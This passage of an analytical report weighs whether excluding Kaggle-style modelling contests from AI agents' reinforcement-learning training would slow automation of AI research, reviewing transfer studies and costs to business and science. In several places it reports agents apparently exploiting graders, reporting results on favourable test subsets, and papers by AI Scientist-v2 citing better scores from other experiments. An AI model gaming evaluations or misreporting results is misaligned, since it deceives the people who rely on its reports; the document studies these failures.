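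ML-Master 2.0 won medals in 56.4% of all MLE-bench contests, averaged over three runs. To measure what the stored advice contributed, Zhu and colleagues removed it and retested the agent on the 22 low-complexity contests. The medal rate was 72.7% with the advice and 54.5% without it, or 16 contests against 12. Each of these figures comes from a single run, so luck could explain part of the gap. The share of valid entries was 95.5% in both cases, so the advice seems to have improved the quality of the solutions rather than the agent's ability to produce a valid one. When the advice was kept but the summaries of earlier rounds were removed, the medal rate was 59.1%, so notes from the contest in progress may matter nearly as much as those from past contests.

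The exclusion rule does not cover any of this because no reinforcement learning takes place. A developer that excluded image contests from training could give its agent advice drawn from hundreds of them and perhaps recover some of the lost performance. This weakens the rule, but it also means a strict version would sacrifice less useful ability, since an agent kept away from Kaggle-style tasks in training could still use such advice to build a model for a lender.

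A partial exemption is also easier to apply to notes than to trained weights. An inspector can read and search notes for advice about training language models and delete it while leaving the rest, which nobody can do with skills that reinforcement learning has spread across billions of weights. Extending the rule to stored notes would be harder to justify, because Kaggle winners publish much of the same advice in their solutions, and an agent with a search tool could look it up.

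## How much of the skill carries over to frontier training research

An agent can gain contest experience through reinforcement learning, imitation or stored notes, but in each case the experience speeds up AI research only if it helps with something other than contests. Training on Kaggle-style tasks makes agents better at new Kaggle-style tasks. It is harder to tell whether it also makes them better at training frontier models, and whether it helps more than the practice a developer would use instead.

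### Excess transfer

A developer that dropped modelling contests from training would not leave its chips idle. It would probably fill the time with ordinary software tasks, which the exclusion rule permits and which also teach an agent to run code, read error messages and try again. The quantity in dispute is therefore the gain on frontier-training tasks from modelling environments, minus the gain from equal training on ordinary software tasks. A short name for it is excess transfer:

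excess transfer = (S_m − S_0) − (S_s − S_0) = S_m − S_s

Here S_0 is the agent's score on frontier-training tasks before the extra training, S_m is its score after practice in modelling environments, and S_s is its score after practice on software. S_0 cancels out, so two copies of the same agent, one trained each way, are enough to measure the excess. S_0 is still useful for checking whether either kind of practice helped.

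In an example with invented figures, a developer makes four copies of one agent, gives three of them extra training of equal cost, and tests all four on tasks about training language models.

| Extra training | Tasks completed | Gain in points | Excess transfer in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | – | – |
| Ordinary software | 15% | 5 | – |
| Kaggle-style contests of all kinds | 18% | 8 | 3 |
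| Contests on tables only | 14% | 4 | −1 |

Excluding contests would lower the agent's score by only 3 points. The contest-trained copy scores 8 points higher than the untrained copy, but software practice would supply 5 of those points. Contests on tables also help in this example, but less than software practice does. A developer that replaced software tasks with contests on tables would slightly delay the automation of research, so exempting those contests would do no harm.

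Equal training can mean an equal number of attempts or an equal amount of computing. These differ greatly because contest code takes much longer to run than a typical software test. Equal computing is the better comparison for the exclusion rule, because the developer is deciding how to spend a computing budget. The answer may also depend on what the agent already knows. Frontier agents have already had a lot of software practice, and if more of it teaches them little, the excess from contests will be larger for them than for a beginner.

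A gap of 3 points is hard to detect. If the agent simply passes or fails each task, and each copy makes n attempts, the standard error of the gap between 18% and 15% is

√((0.18 × 0.82 + 0.15 × 0.85) / n)

The gap reaches twice its standard error only at about 1,200 attempts, and published studies of agents trained on modelling tasks use far fewer.

A limited search also found no study of modelling tasks with the right control, a copy of the agent given equal practice on software. *GlyphBench* (2026) has a similar control for a different subject. It trains a model on games and compares its performance on outside reasoning problems with that of one model trained on maths and another trained on code. The available studies of modelling tasks therefore estimate only S_m − S_0, the gain before subtracting what equal practice on software would have added. The excess has to be guessed from what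 the agents seem to have learned.

### Practice on generated research tasks

In *ML-AutoResearch*, Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) come closest to testing transfer to language-model training. They had GPT-5 propose 1,000 machine learning topics, ranging from spotting anomalies in tables to games between several agents, and turn them into tasks. Each task has a description, usually a real dataset from Hugging Face, a working baseline to improve, and a program that scores the result. The pipeline found no valid dataset for 86 topics. GPT-5 tested the rest, repairing or rewriting broken code, but never got 359 of them to work, which left 555 tasks.

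GPT-5 attempted each task up to 256 times and beat the baseline at least once on 360 of them. Cai, Saeidi and Behl cut about 34,000 recorded attempts to 17,000 by dropping those that were weak or too long. They then trained three Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights, to imitate what GPT-5 had done.

They tested the models on MLGym, a set of 13 tasks that includes house-price prediction, image classification, several games and training a small language model. Over three runs per model, the average combined score rose by 5.7% for the smallest model, 9.1% for the middle one and 5.9% for the largest. When they repeated the training itself with different random seeds, the gains for the two larger models fell to 4.4% and 4.0%. The spread among the retrained copies was about as large as those gains.

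Much of the improvement came from producing valid results more often. The 8-billion-weight model produced a valid result in 21 of 39 runs before training and 38 afterwards, and the 14-billion-weight model went from 29 to 38. Result quality changed much less on the two tasks most directly relevant to the exclusion rule. In the table, R² is the share of price variation the model explains. A higher R² and a lower loss are better. The number of valid runs out of three is in brackets.

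| Weights | House prices, R² before | R² after | Language model, loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.596 (2) | 0.880 (3) | 4.924 (2) | 4.922 (3) |
| 8 billion | 0.899 (3) | 0.914 (3) | 4.931 (1) | 4.919 (3) |
| 14 billion | 0.908 (3) | 0.918 (3) | no valid run (0) | 4.917 (3) |

After training, the agents could reliably get a language model's training script to run and submit the result, but they hardly improved the language model. Its loss fell by less than 0.3% where a comparison is possible. Getting a run to finish is useful in research, though ordinary software practice probably teaches much of that skill. Before training, the agents mostly failed by making one useless edit after another until they ran out of turns. Afterwards they broke out of these loops and tried something else, which an agent could also learn to do by fixing bugs in a website.

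Some of the scores are also suspiciously high. On a task to write captions for photographs, the 14-billion-weight agent averaged 0.760 over three runs with a standard deviation of 0.416, which is consistent with two runs scoring exactly 1 and one scoring 0.28. A score of 1 would mean that almost every phrase matched the captions people had written. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, the agent's figures are consistent with one failed run and two with perfect accuracy. The most likely explanation is that the agent found the answers or exploited the grader. If so, some of the rise in the combined score did not come from better modelling.

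On MLAgentBench, which has different code and different graders, the gains were larger but very uneven.

| Weights | Average score before | Average score after | Standard deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.000 | 0.101 | 0.100 |
| 8 billion | 0.044 | 0.215 | 0.212 |
| 14 billion | 0.126 | 0.420 | 0.193 |

The middle model's three runs after training scored 0.425, 0.219 and 0. Only the largest model's gain clearly exceeds the spread between runs. One of the tasks, BabyLM, involves training a small language model, which the largest model managed in two of three runs.

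The last test, AutoResearch, resembles Karpathy's experiment. The agent gets the training script of a small language model and has to find better hyperparameters. The score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, and lower is better. On their first attempt, the trained agents did 5% better than the baselines, an improvement such as a fall from 1.00 to 0.95 bits per byte.

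This is the most direct evidence that practice on varied modelling tasks helps an agent train language models, but it is limited. The 5% is one figure for all the trained agents together. An agent that proposes a good learning rate on its first try may have learned it from GPT-5's recorded attempts, which reflect GPT-5's knowledge of sensible settings as well as its working habits. Cai, Saeidi and Behl checked whether the benefits depended on GPT-5 by using recorded attempts from a weaker model, Qwen3-32B, on the same tasks. The gains on MLGym were 3.0% for the middle model and 3.2% for the largest, but scores in individual runs ranged from 0.55 to 1.75, so chance could easily account for the gains.

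The study also differs from the case the exclusion rule addresses. The agents learned by imitating a stronger model, which the rule would permit, and Cai, Saeidi and Behl describe reinforcement learning on their tasks as the natural next step. The tasks covered images, language and games as well as tables, so the results don't show what the tabular tasks contributed. The agents also practised with MLGym's own interface, and the authors accept that familiarity with it may have raised the MLGym scores. The largest model has 14 billion weights and at first could not complete many of the tasks. A frontier agent can probably already do most of what these models learned.

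### MLExpert outside Kaggle

Du and colleagues tested a larger model, their 35-billion-parameter MLExpert, on three kinds of work other than contests. Unlike the ML-AutoResearch agents, MLExpert had been trained with reinforcement learning.

The first test was NatureBench Lite, which has ten tasks based on scientific papers from the Nature family of journals. *Frontis-MA1* (2026), a report on another model trained for machine learning engineering, supplied the choice of tasks. The score compares the agent's result a with the published result b:

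g = (a − b) / |b|

The score g is the agent's relative improvement over the paper's result, with the sign reversed for metrics where lower is better. The agent matches the paper if g is at least 0 and surpasses it if g is above 0.1. If a paper reported an accuracy of 0.80 and the agent reached 0.90, g would be 0.125, which counts as surpassing it. MLExpert at least matched the published result on seven of the ten tasks and surpassed it on five, while its base model matched it on four and surpassed it on none.

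Those striking gains are poor evidence of transfer from Kaggle. MLExpert's training included 224 recorded sessions on scientific tasks, which Du and colleagues had built from Nature-family papers by the same method as NatureBench. The training tasks were therefore the same kind as the test tasks, although the data did not overlap. MLExpert's score also comes from a single evaluation, and another model of the same size, Nex-N2.5-mini, matched the published result on eight tasks.

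In another test, the agent had to improve a scaffold, which is a program that calls a language model and processes its answers. The model was GPT-4.1-nano, with its weights fixed, and the problems came from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The agent could change the prompts, add checks or take votes among several answers, but the scaffold could call the model at most ten times per problem. The agent developed the scaffold on the 2025 exam, and Du and colleagues then tested it on the 2023, 2024 and 2026 exams.

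| Who wrote the scaffold | Accuracy on the other exams | Calls per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the starting version) | 20.0% | 1.00 |
| MLExpert's base model | 23.3% | 5.74 |
| MLExpert before reinforcement learning | 38.1% | 3.51 |
| MLExpert after reinforcement learning | 43.7% | 8.40 |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0% | 8.65 |
| GLM-5.3 | 48.1% | 9.39 |

The rise from 38.1% to 43.7% comes closest to measuring what reinforcement learning on contests adds elsewhere, because medals determined the reward at that stage. It amounts to about five problems out of 90. Each version of MLExpert contributed only one scaffold, so repeating the search might give a different gap. The later scaffold also makes 2.4 times as many calls, so some of the improvement may come from using more computing power on each problem. Even if the gain is real, writing a scaffold doesn't involve training a model, and an agent could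 plausibly learn to do it from ordinary software tasks.

The third kind of work was algorithm design. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu et al., 2026) contains 140 tasks in 12 areas of machine learning. In each task, the agent has to improve one component of a system and show that the improvement holds in other settings and at other scales. Du and colleagues used one task from each area and gave the agent five hours per task. MLExpert averaged 0.425 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.322 for its base model. It beat the base model on ten tasks and did worse on one, and both scored zero on the remaining task.

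Four tasks account for 87% of the total gain, and the other eight improved by an average of only 0.02. The four involve finding causal relationships in data, controlling a simulated agent, balancing several objectives at once, and choosing the order in which a language model fills in masked words. On the last, which is the most relevant to language models, the score rose from 0.148 to 0.387. On compressing a trained network's weights, another task that matters to frontier developers, it rose only from 0.444 to 0.457.

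For NatureBench and algorithm design, Du and colleagues compare only the base model with the finished one, so the gains combine the effects of general coding sessions, scientific sessions, recorded contests and reinforcement learning. Contests made up about 90% of the training examples in the second stage of imitation, so they may well have contributed a lot. But the general coding stage had already raised the medal rate by nine points before the model saw any recorded contests. Du and colleagues do not report that intermediate version's results on the outside tests, which would have been a rough stand-in for the missing software control.

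*Sage-A1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai laboratory that also worked on MLExpert, is even harder to interpret. Its developers used the same kind of contest pipeline and the same reinforcement learning method, but trained a single model on contests together with software, web search and scientific tasks. They report that it matches or beats two other models of its size on all twelve of their benchmarks. A large developer would probably also mix contests with other tasks, and an outsider could not tell from the finished model how much the contests had contributed.

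### How widely reinforcement learning spreads

There is little direct evidence, but studies of other environments can suggest how much transfer to expect. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained agents in one environment and tested them in four others. The five environments are an online shop, a question-answering task with a search engine, a crafting game based on Minecraft, a simulated household and a simple grid world. The table gives the scores for the larger of their two models, which has 7 billion weights. Scores in bold are for the environment the agent trained in.

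| Trained in | Shop | Questions | Crafting | Household | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| Shop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| Questions | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| Crafting | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| Household | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 |
| Grid world | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** |

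On average, this model gained 41.5 points in the environment it had trained in and 3.4 points in the others. A model with 3 billion weights gained 50.7 and 3.3 points respectively. If contests followed the same pattern, a large rise in the medal rate would come with only a small gain in skill at AI research.

Individual results vary widely around the averages. Practice on questions raised the shop score by 18.5 points, more than it raised the score on questions. Both environments require searching, and the agent had learned to pick out the important details and use them in its queries. Practice in the grid world lowered the shop score by 18.3 points. The grid world lists the available actions at every step, and the agent had come to depend on that list. An agent trained on contests could similarly come to depend on clean data and a ready-made metric, and then do worse on research problems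 that supply neither.

In Xi and colleagues' study, transfer seems to follow shared skills rather than shared subject matter. A contest and a language-model training run share skills such as comparing experiments fairly, so transfer between them may be more like transfer between the study's question-answering and shopping tasks than between its grid-world and shopping tasks. The study doesn't show which comparison is better, because it used small models and included no software or machine learning environments.

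They also found that practice in one environment can help an agent learn another. The 7-billion-weight model scored 80.9 in the crafting game when it trained only there, and 82.5 when it had trained in the shop first. The difference is small, but it suggests a benefit that wouldn't appear if the agent were tested in the second environment before training there. Even if training on contests doesn't directly improve an agent's frontier research, it might make later training in that research slightly more effective.

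Training on software tasks appears to transfer quite well. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on coding tasks raised a model's scores on six external benchmarks by 4.7 to 20.0 points. On SWE-Marathon, where a single build takes hours, the model completed five of 20 tasks, up from one, although it had not trained on any tasks of that length.

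The paper attributes the improvement to better working habits rather than new knowledge. After training, the model was more likely to implement the whole specification, derive its tests from the requirements, check that earlier features still worked, and create its own reference answers when a task supplied none. Those habits would help a researcher too, since creating reference answers is much like setting aside validation data, and checking earlier features is like checking that a new training method hasn't made something else worse. The more of these habits an agent learns from software tasks, the more must be subtracted from any gain credited to contests. However, SWE-Marathon tests software work, so the result doesn't show that the habits carry over to training language models.

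How much of the skill carries over may also differ from model to model. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained two models, Qwen3 and Gemma-3, on the same maths problems. Both improved at maths, but on many other tasks their scores moved in opposite directions. Adding code to Qwen3's training improved its coding without improving everything else. An experiment on one model would therefore not settle whether contests are safe to exempt.

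### Engineering skill and research skill

How much any transfer matters depends on what still limits agents. Lyu and colleagues designed MLS-Bench to separate inventing new methods from tuning existing ones. In the lender's contest, trying 1,000 combinations of tree depth and learning rate would be tuning, while replacing gradient boosting with a new way of learning from tables would be invention. A new method earns little credit on the benchmark if it works on only one dataset or model size.

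Agents tested in early 2026 were still far from reliably beating methods designed by people, and they were better at tuning methods than inventing them. They had difficulty proposing ideas, and they also lacked the scientific insight to plan experiments, check their claims and find out whether a method would hold at larger scales. Contests mostly give practice at tuning, which agents already do better. They include some checking, since the agent has to judge whether a change has really improved its predictions, but they rarely require it to show that a method works beyond one dataset.

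Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found a similar division in real research. They took two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each paper, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The people who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work.

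The agents did all of the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result. Two papers are a small sample, and researchers may judge an approach harshly if it differs from their own. But they know the problem better than an outside reviewer would, and the agents could not look up the answers because the papers were unpublished.

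If agents can already complete the engineering in a research project, practising it on contests won't remove the main obstacle to automating research. This gives some support to exempting contests, but the exclusion rule is also meant to slow partial automation. The result also describes models from mid-2026, and the main obstacle can change as models improve.

### Agent systems that attempt both kinds of task

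A few systems have attempted both Kaggle contests and language-model training, so we can see whether success at one goes with success at the other. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that reads the literature, runs experiments and writes up the results. The system attempted five MLE-bench contests of medium or high complexity, none of them tabular. It won two gold medals and two silvers, and finished above the median in the fifth contest.

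ScientistOne also competed in Parameter Golf, an OpenAI competition to train the best language model within strict limits, including a cap on model size. It scored 1.0600, where lower is better. The best leaderboard entry at the cut-off date in April 2026 had scored 1.0611, though other entrants have since beaten that score.

This is only correlational evidence that one skill serves both purposes, because Meng and colleagues did not train an agent on contests and then measure what changed. A strong underlying language model would help with both kinds of task, whatever it had practised. ScientistOne also had the earlier leaderboard solutions to study, and its score was only 0.1% better than the best of them. A rival system, DeepScientist, won medals in three of the five contests, but its language model was over the size limit and did not count. Results from only two systems are weak evidence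 about transfer either way.

### The experiment that would settle it

A limited search found no experiment that trained an agent only on tabular tasks and then tested it on language-model training, so any estimate of the excess transfer from tabular tasks is a guess. Zero or slightly below is reasonable, because the clearest gains in the studies of modelling tasks are in finishing runs and recovering from errors, which agents also learn from software practice. The excess is more likely to be positive for contests that involve large neural networks, where the agent practises steps that frontier researchers also use, such as setting learning rates and fine-tuning pretrained models.

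The experiment would be simple. Researchers could start with an open-weight model and make the four copies in the invented example: one with no extra training, one trained on software, one on contests of all kinds and one on tables only. They would train the last three with the same reinforcement learning method and amount of computing, then test all four on small language-model training tasks. If each attempt took five chip-hours at $3 per chip-hour, 1,200 attempts per copy would cost $18,000, or $72,000 for all four. Training the copies and repeating the experiment with other random seeds and base models would add to this. A frontier developer could easily afford it, and so could some academic groups.

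The researchers could also test directly whether the same copies can tell a real improvement from a lucky score. They could prepare 200 changes to a small training run and test each one many times to establish which ones help. Each copy would see the results of only one or two runs per change and have to say which changes to keep.

An audit by Meng and colleagues suggests that research agents need this skill. They tried to reproduce the scores in papers written by five AI systems. For one system, AI Scientist-v2, only 5 of 12 papers passed. In four of the seven failures, the paper reported a better score from a different experiment instead of the presented solution's score. In one case, the solution scored 22.79 but the paper reported 25.39. A contest with hidden test labels would penalise an agent that chose its final entry by a lucky validation score, so training on contests could plausibly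 discourage a similar mistake. Contests on tabular data offer this practice as readily as contests on images. If the copy trained on tables did much better than the copy trained on software, even a narrow exemption would give agents a skill that AI research needs.

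## What exclusion would cost business and science

If this experiment showed that tabular modelling contests teach agents something AI research needs, a developer would have a reason to exclude the contests, but would still have to consider what everyone else would lose.

### Where predictive modelling is useful

Lenders use predictive models to decide who gets a loan, card companies to spot fraudulent payments, and shops to decide how much stock to order. Hospitals use them to estimate which patients are at risk. *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (Sergazinov, Chistyakov and colleagues, 2026) lists finance, healthcare, recommender systems and scientific data analysis among the uses of tabular data.

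*AgenticDataBench* (2026) gives an idea of the commercial work. Of its 344 data science tasks, 102 are real ones from Ant Group, the Chinese company behind Alipay. The average task has 493 megabytes of data, and its solution takes 114 lines of code and combines more than 20 skills.

For *Automating ML for Science* (2026), Zhong, Li and colleagues sorted the 497 papers accepted in 2025 by the NeurIPS conference's track for new datasets and benchmarks, and 207 of them concerned a scientific or technical field. They then studied uses of machine learning such as forecasting how much carbon forests store, finding dead trees in aerial photographs, predicting the octane number of fuels and estimating the flow of power through an electricity grid.

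All this is good evidence that people use predictive models widely, but it doesn't show how much they gain, because these works measure prediction error rather than profit or patients' health. Tunguz's recollection that good features could bring in hundreds of millions in advertising revenue is only an anecdote. The total value of predictive modelling would also overstate the loss from exclusion, because the rule would remove only a small part of that value.

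### What an agent would lose

Under the exclusion rule, analysts could still use their methods, and agents could still write code for boosted trees. Agents would lose only the extra performance they would gain from training in modelling environments.

Suppose a lender loses $4 million a year to bad loans. A model built by an agent trained on modelling contests would cut those losses by 20%, or $800,000, and one built by an agent without that training would cut them by 19%, or $760,000. Exclusion would then cost this lender $40,000 a year, or less if an analyst improved the second model.

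Unreliable agents could cost more than slightly inaccurate ones. In this invented example, if the unpractised agent's model is useless one time in ten and nobody notices, its average value falls to $684,000 and the cost of exclusion rises to $116,000. It therefore matters whether practice makes agents more accurate or more dependable.

Three recent benchmarks test agents on realistic modelling problems and show where they fall short. None compares agents that have practised in modelling environments with agents that haven't, so the benchmarks don't show how the rule would affect those shortcomings.

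### Bank customers and shop visits

*TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) tested ten open-weight models on four tabular Kaggle contests. One involved predicting which customers would leave a bank, and another the number of visits to shops in Würzburg, Germany. The other two were practice contests from Kaggle's playground series. The agents had no internet access, and the models could not have memorised the solutions because the contests began after the models' training data ended. Each agent had 4, 10 or 20 minutes.

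The bank contest scores models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen customer who left above a randomly chosen one who stayed. The shop contest uses a measure of average error. The table gives median scores over five runs.

| Contest | Best model, 4 minutes | Best model, 20 minutes | A weak model, 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customers (higher is better) | 0.9267 | 0.9280 | 0.8131 |
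| Shop visits (lower is better) | 0.0668 | 0.0655 | 0.1075 |

Out of 10,000 pairs of bank customers, the best 20-minute model would rank only 13 more pairs correctly than the best 4-minute model. That gain may not come from the extra time, because agents with 20 minutes also got instructions focused on XGBoost. The weak model would rank about 1,150 fewer pairs correctly. In one playground contest, many models scored within a few ten-thousandths of each other.

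A good score on these tables is therefore easy to reach, and the models differed more in how reliably they reached it. GLM-4.7-Flash, the weak model in the shop contest, was very erratic. The middle half of its runs had errors ranging from 0.070, close to the best model's, to 0.222, more than three times the best model's. Pinchuk took each median over the first five successful runs, so runs that produced no valid entry did not worsen the scores.

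Training on contests might well fix this kind of failure. In the studies that tried it, agents produced valid entries more often, which was one of the clearest gains. A lender using an agent without this training could therefore get somewhat less reliable work, though training on ordinary software tasks probably teaches much of the same care. The ten models all date from 2025, so current frontier agents are probably more reliable.

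### Scientific benchmarks

AGENT4SCI, a test built by Zhong and colleagues, is based on published research instead of contests. Its 25 tasks come from 20 benchmarks in 11 scientific fields. For each task, an agent receives the paper, the code, the training data and the best published model it could reproduce. It then has 12 hours on eight Nvidia H200 chips to improve that model. A second agent scores the result on test data that the first never sees, and a third checks for cheating.

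At least one of the four agents beat the published model on every benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 improved the scores by 10.4% on average, Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 9.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro by 6.8% and Codex with GPT-5.4 by 4.4%. Two benchmarks account for more than half of Opus's total improvement, and its average on the other 18 is 5.4%. Two of the four lead researchers work at Anthropic and the other two were on its fellowship programme, but they warn against treating the averages as a ranking of the agents.

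Agents can already help scientists, mostly with ordinary engineering. They tuned learning rates, made networks deeper or wider, and swapped one pretrained network for another. They rarely offered insights into the scientific problem.

Zhong and colleagues also ran Opus on six benchmarks, allowing it to change only the hyperparameters. The table compares the improvement in that single restricted run with the average improvement in four unrestricted runs.

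| Benchmark | Hyperparameters only | No restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Changing objects in the night sky | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Activity of DNA sequences | 2.7% | 6.1% |
| Possible dark-matter signals | 3.5% | 7.5% |
| Properties of chemical mixtures | 1.4% | 11.6% |
| Images of Mars | 4.3% | 45.9% |
| Power flow in electricity grids | 4.6% | 47.9% |

The largest gains came from changes that hyperparameter search can't make. On the images of Mars, Opus replaced the network with a better one. On power flow, it changed what the network was trained to minimise, but it found that idea in only two of the four runs.

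AGENT4SCI does not class any of its tasks as tabular, and most involve training or adapting neural networks on images, sequences or graphs. If practice makes agents better at this work, a partial exemption for boosted trees and regression would preserve little of the benefit to science. Business would gain more from such an exemption.

Some of the agents' weaknesses seem fixable without training. The agents often left chips idle, presented standard techniques as new ideas, and kept tuning small details once they found something that worked. Zhong and colleagues wrote three short sets of instructions to counter these habits, including an hourly check on whether the agent is only adjusting hyperparameters. With these instructions, the average improvement rose from 10.4% to 20.1% for Opus and from 4.4% to 8.1% for Codex. They designed the instructions after studying failures on these tasks,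 so the gain may be smaller on other tasks. But a scientist could give similar instructions to an agent that had never practised on contests.

Other weaknesses are harder to fix with instructions. In a three-day run on forest carbon, Codex combined dozens of models despite having the instructions. The blend cut the validation error by 37%, but on the test data the error was 25% higher than the published model's. The paper describes the test score as a single model's, so the two figures may not be fully comparable, but Zhong and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting the validation data. Contests with hidden labels penalise this mistake. An agent that had learned to avoid it would be more useful to an ecologist, and probably to an AI laboratory too.

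Tidy data also made the agents look more trustworthy. In a pilot study on the original research code, agents gamed the evaluation in 5 of 12 tasks, for example by reporting results on a favourable part of the test set. The audits found no cheating after the researchers cleaned up the tasks and hid the test data. Many companies' data and code are probably more like the pilot's than the finished benchmark's, so they would need similar safeguards whether or not their agents had trained on contests.

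### Medical scans

Agents have done much worse on medical images. *ReX-MLE* (Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar, 2025) adapted 20 challenges from ten medical imaging competitions, with tasks such as outlining strokes on brain scans and finding diseased teeth on X-rays. It tested three agent systems, AIDE, ML-Master and R&D-Agent, all running GPT-5, with 24 hours per challenge.

The score is a percentile against the leading human entrants:

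percentile = 1 − (rank − 1) / n

Here n is the number of people in the comparison, usually ten. An agent that ranks first gets 100%, and one that ranks behind all ten people gets 0%. AIDE averaged 9.05%, ML-Master 4.53% and R&D-Agent 12.15%.

These percentiles compare agents with only the top ten entrants in each competition, so an agent could beat hundreds of others and still get 0%. But many of the underlying results were also poor in absolute terms. On stroke scans, the score measures how well the agent's outline overlaps with an expert's, and 1 is a perfect match. The best human entry scored 0.79, while the three agents scored 0.04, 0.00 and 0.02, which would be useless to a doctor.

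More time did not reliably improve the agents' results. Kenia and colleagues gave them 72 hours on four of the challenges. Based on the published figures, R&D-Agent's average percentile on those four rose from about 25% to 33% and ML-Master's from 0% to 14.5%, while AIDE's fell from about 16.5% to 6%.

Giving agents the winners' own reports did not reliably help either. On ten medical contests from MLE-bench, the agent AIDE did better with the winner's report on four, did worse on five, and produced no valid result on the tenth with or without it. Kenia and colleagues conclude that the agents lacked engineering skill as well as medical knowledge. The agents typically used only 10–20% of the chip's memory and often overlooked nnU-Net, a popular program for outlining structures in scans.

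If they are right, practice on similar challenges could help a great deal. Exclusion may do the most harm here, because a working stroke detector is worth far more than 13 extra pairs of bank customers. An exemption for tables would not help here either, because the agents would have to practise training large neural networks on three-dimensional images.

Better general models may close part of the gap without such practice. ML-Master's score on stroke scans rose from 0.00 to 0.65 when it used Claude instead of GPT-5. Kenia and colleagues treat differences between models as secondary, since 0.65 still reached only the 25th percentile, but that is a very large gain from changing one model. The benchmark tested models from 2025, so its scores probably understate what agents can do now.

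### If software practice teaches the same skills

Whether exclusion costs much depends on what agents would learn without contests. Let t be the benefit to users from what an agent learns about tables, and r the benefit from learning the routine of running experiments. Ordinary software practice supplies a fraction f of r. If table knowledge is useless for AI research and the routine is equally useful everywhere, excluding contests has two effects:

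loss to users = t + (1 − f)·r

loss to AI research = (1 − f)·r

Suppose t is 2 and r is 8. If software practice supplies 90% of the routine, users lose 2.8 under exclusion, while AI research loses only 0.8. If software practice supplies 25%, users lose 8 and AI research loses 6. Exclusion therefore withholds more from AI research only when users also lose more.

Some evidence suggests that f could be high. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* cites earlier work by the same group in which a model trained on long office tasks, none involving software engineering, improved from 20.5% to 26.3% on the software engineering benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. If training on office work can improve an agent's software engineering, then training on software engineering may give it much of what it needs to run modelling experiments. This is only a hint, because SWE-Bench Pro does not test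 model training.

The next table shows what an exemption for tabular tasks would restore, assuming either that developers can teach an agent about tabular data without the experimental routine, or that the agent always learns both together.

| | Table knowledge can be taught separately | Agents learn both together |
|---|---|---|
| Software practice supplies 90% of the routine | Users regain 2 of the 2.8 they lost; AI research regains nothing | Users regain 2.8; AI research regains 0.8 |
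| Software practice supplies 25% of the routine | Users regain 2 of the 8 they lost; AI research regains nothing | Users regain 8; AI research regains 6 |

If table knowledge can be taught separately, an exemption is worth having in both rows, because it helps users without speeding up AI research. If agents learn both together, an exemption undoes the exclusion completely, and the developer has to decide how bad that is. Let w be the harm from each unit of skill that AI research regains, compared with the benefit of each unit that users regain. Exclusion is then better if

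w > 1 + t / ((1 − f)·r)

With these numbers, w has to be above 3.5 in the top row and above about 1.33 in the bottom row. The more an agent learns from software practice, the harder it is to justify excluding contests, because the rule withholds less from AI research while users still lose what the agent would have learned about tables.

The choice therefore depends mainly on whether agents can gain table-specific skill without research skill. In a complete contest they probably can't, because the agent also practises the experimental routine. A developer that wants only the table-specific skill would have to teach it another way.

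### AutoML tools and narrow models

Sergazinov and colleagues used Claude Code with Opus 4.8 to compare two setups. In the first, the agent supplies ideas and ordinary software runs the experiments. In the second, a loop like Karpathy's, the agent runs the experiments itself.

On four datasets, the loop cost $20 to $50 per dataset and performed 0.1% worse than a standard hyperparameter search. The agent tended to use only a few techniques and was bad at choosing numerical settings. In the alternative method, the agent never saw the data. It wrote many versions of each part of a model, such as different ways to rescale a column, and a standard search program tried combinations of them on each dataset. This cost about $10 per type of model and performed 1.3% better than the standard search.

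The extra options improved LightGBM, the gradient boosting program, by an average of 0.8% across 45 datasets. The gains were largest on small and medium datasets where the task was to predict a number, and they mostly vanished on large ones. For one neural network whose standard settings were already very good, the extra options made classification slightly worse on medium and large datasets.

This substitute is consistent with the purpose of the exclusion rule. The agent contributes knowledge it could have learned from published papers, and the search program does the comparing, so the developer doesn't need to train the agent to do it. But AutoML tools still don't do most of the data preparation, and *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) cites evidence that they often fail to beat simple methods when data are scarce.

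A narrow model can also do the predicting. Fu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *TabFM-Auto*, combined an agent with TabFM, a tabular foundation model whose weights stayed fixed. The agent cleaned the table, added columns, chose which rows to show TabFM and adjusted its predictions. In a task about the noise of air flowing past a wing, the agent recognised the physics from the column names and added standard ratios from aeroacoustics. TabFM's error fell from 1.073 to 0.888.

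On the 51 datasets of TabArena, the best of the five versions raised TabFM's Elo rating from 1785 to 2013. The weakest, which used the cheaper Gemini 3.8 Flash, raised it to 1940, about two-thirds of the gain. So a less capable agent can still be quite useful when a narrow model makes the predictions. But an agent that hasn't been trained on similar tasks might not do as well, since Google may have trained Gemini on them.

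TabFM poses little risk under the rule, because it only fills in columns and can't write code or plan a training run. Training the agent that works with it is less clearly safe. The rule might allow Fu and colleagues' set-up as a reinforcement learning environment, since TabFM is already trained. But the agent would make up to 96 attempts per dataset and keep the changes that did best in validation, so it would get much the same practice as it would from contests.

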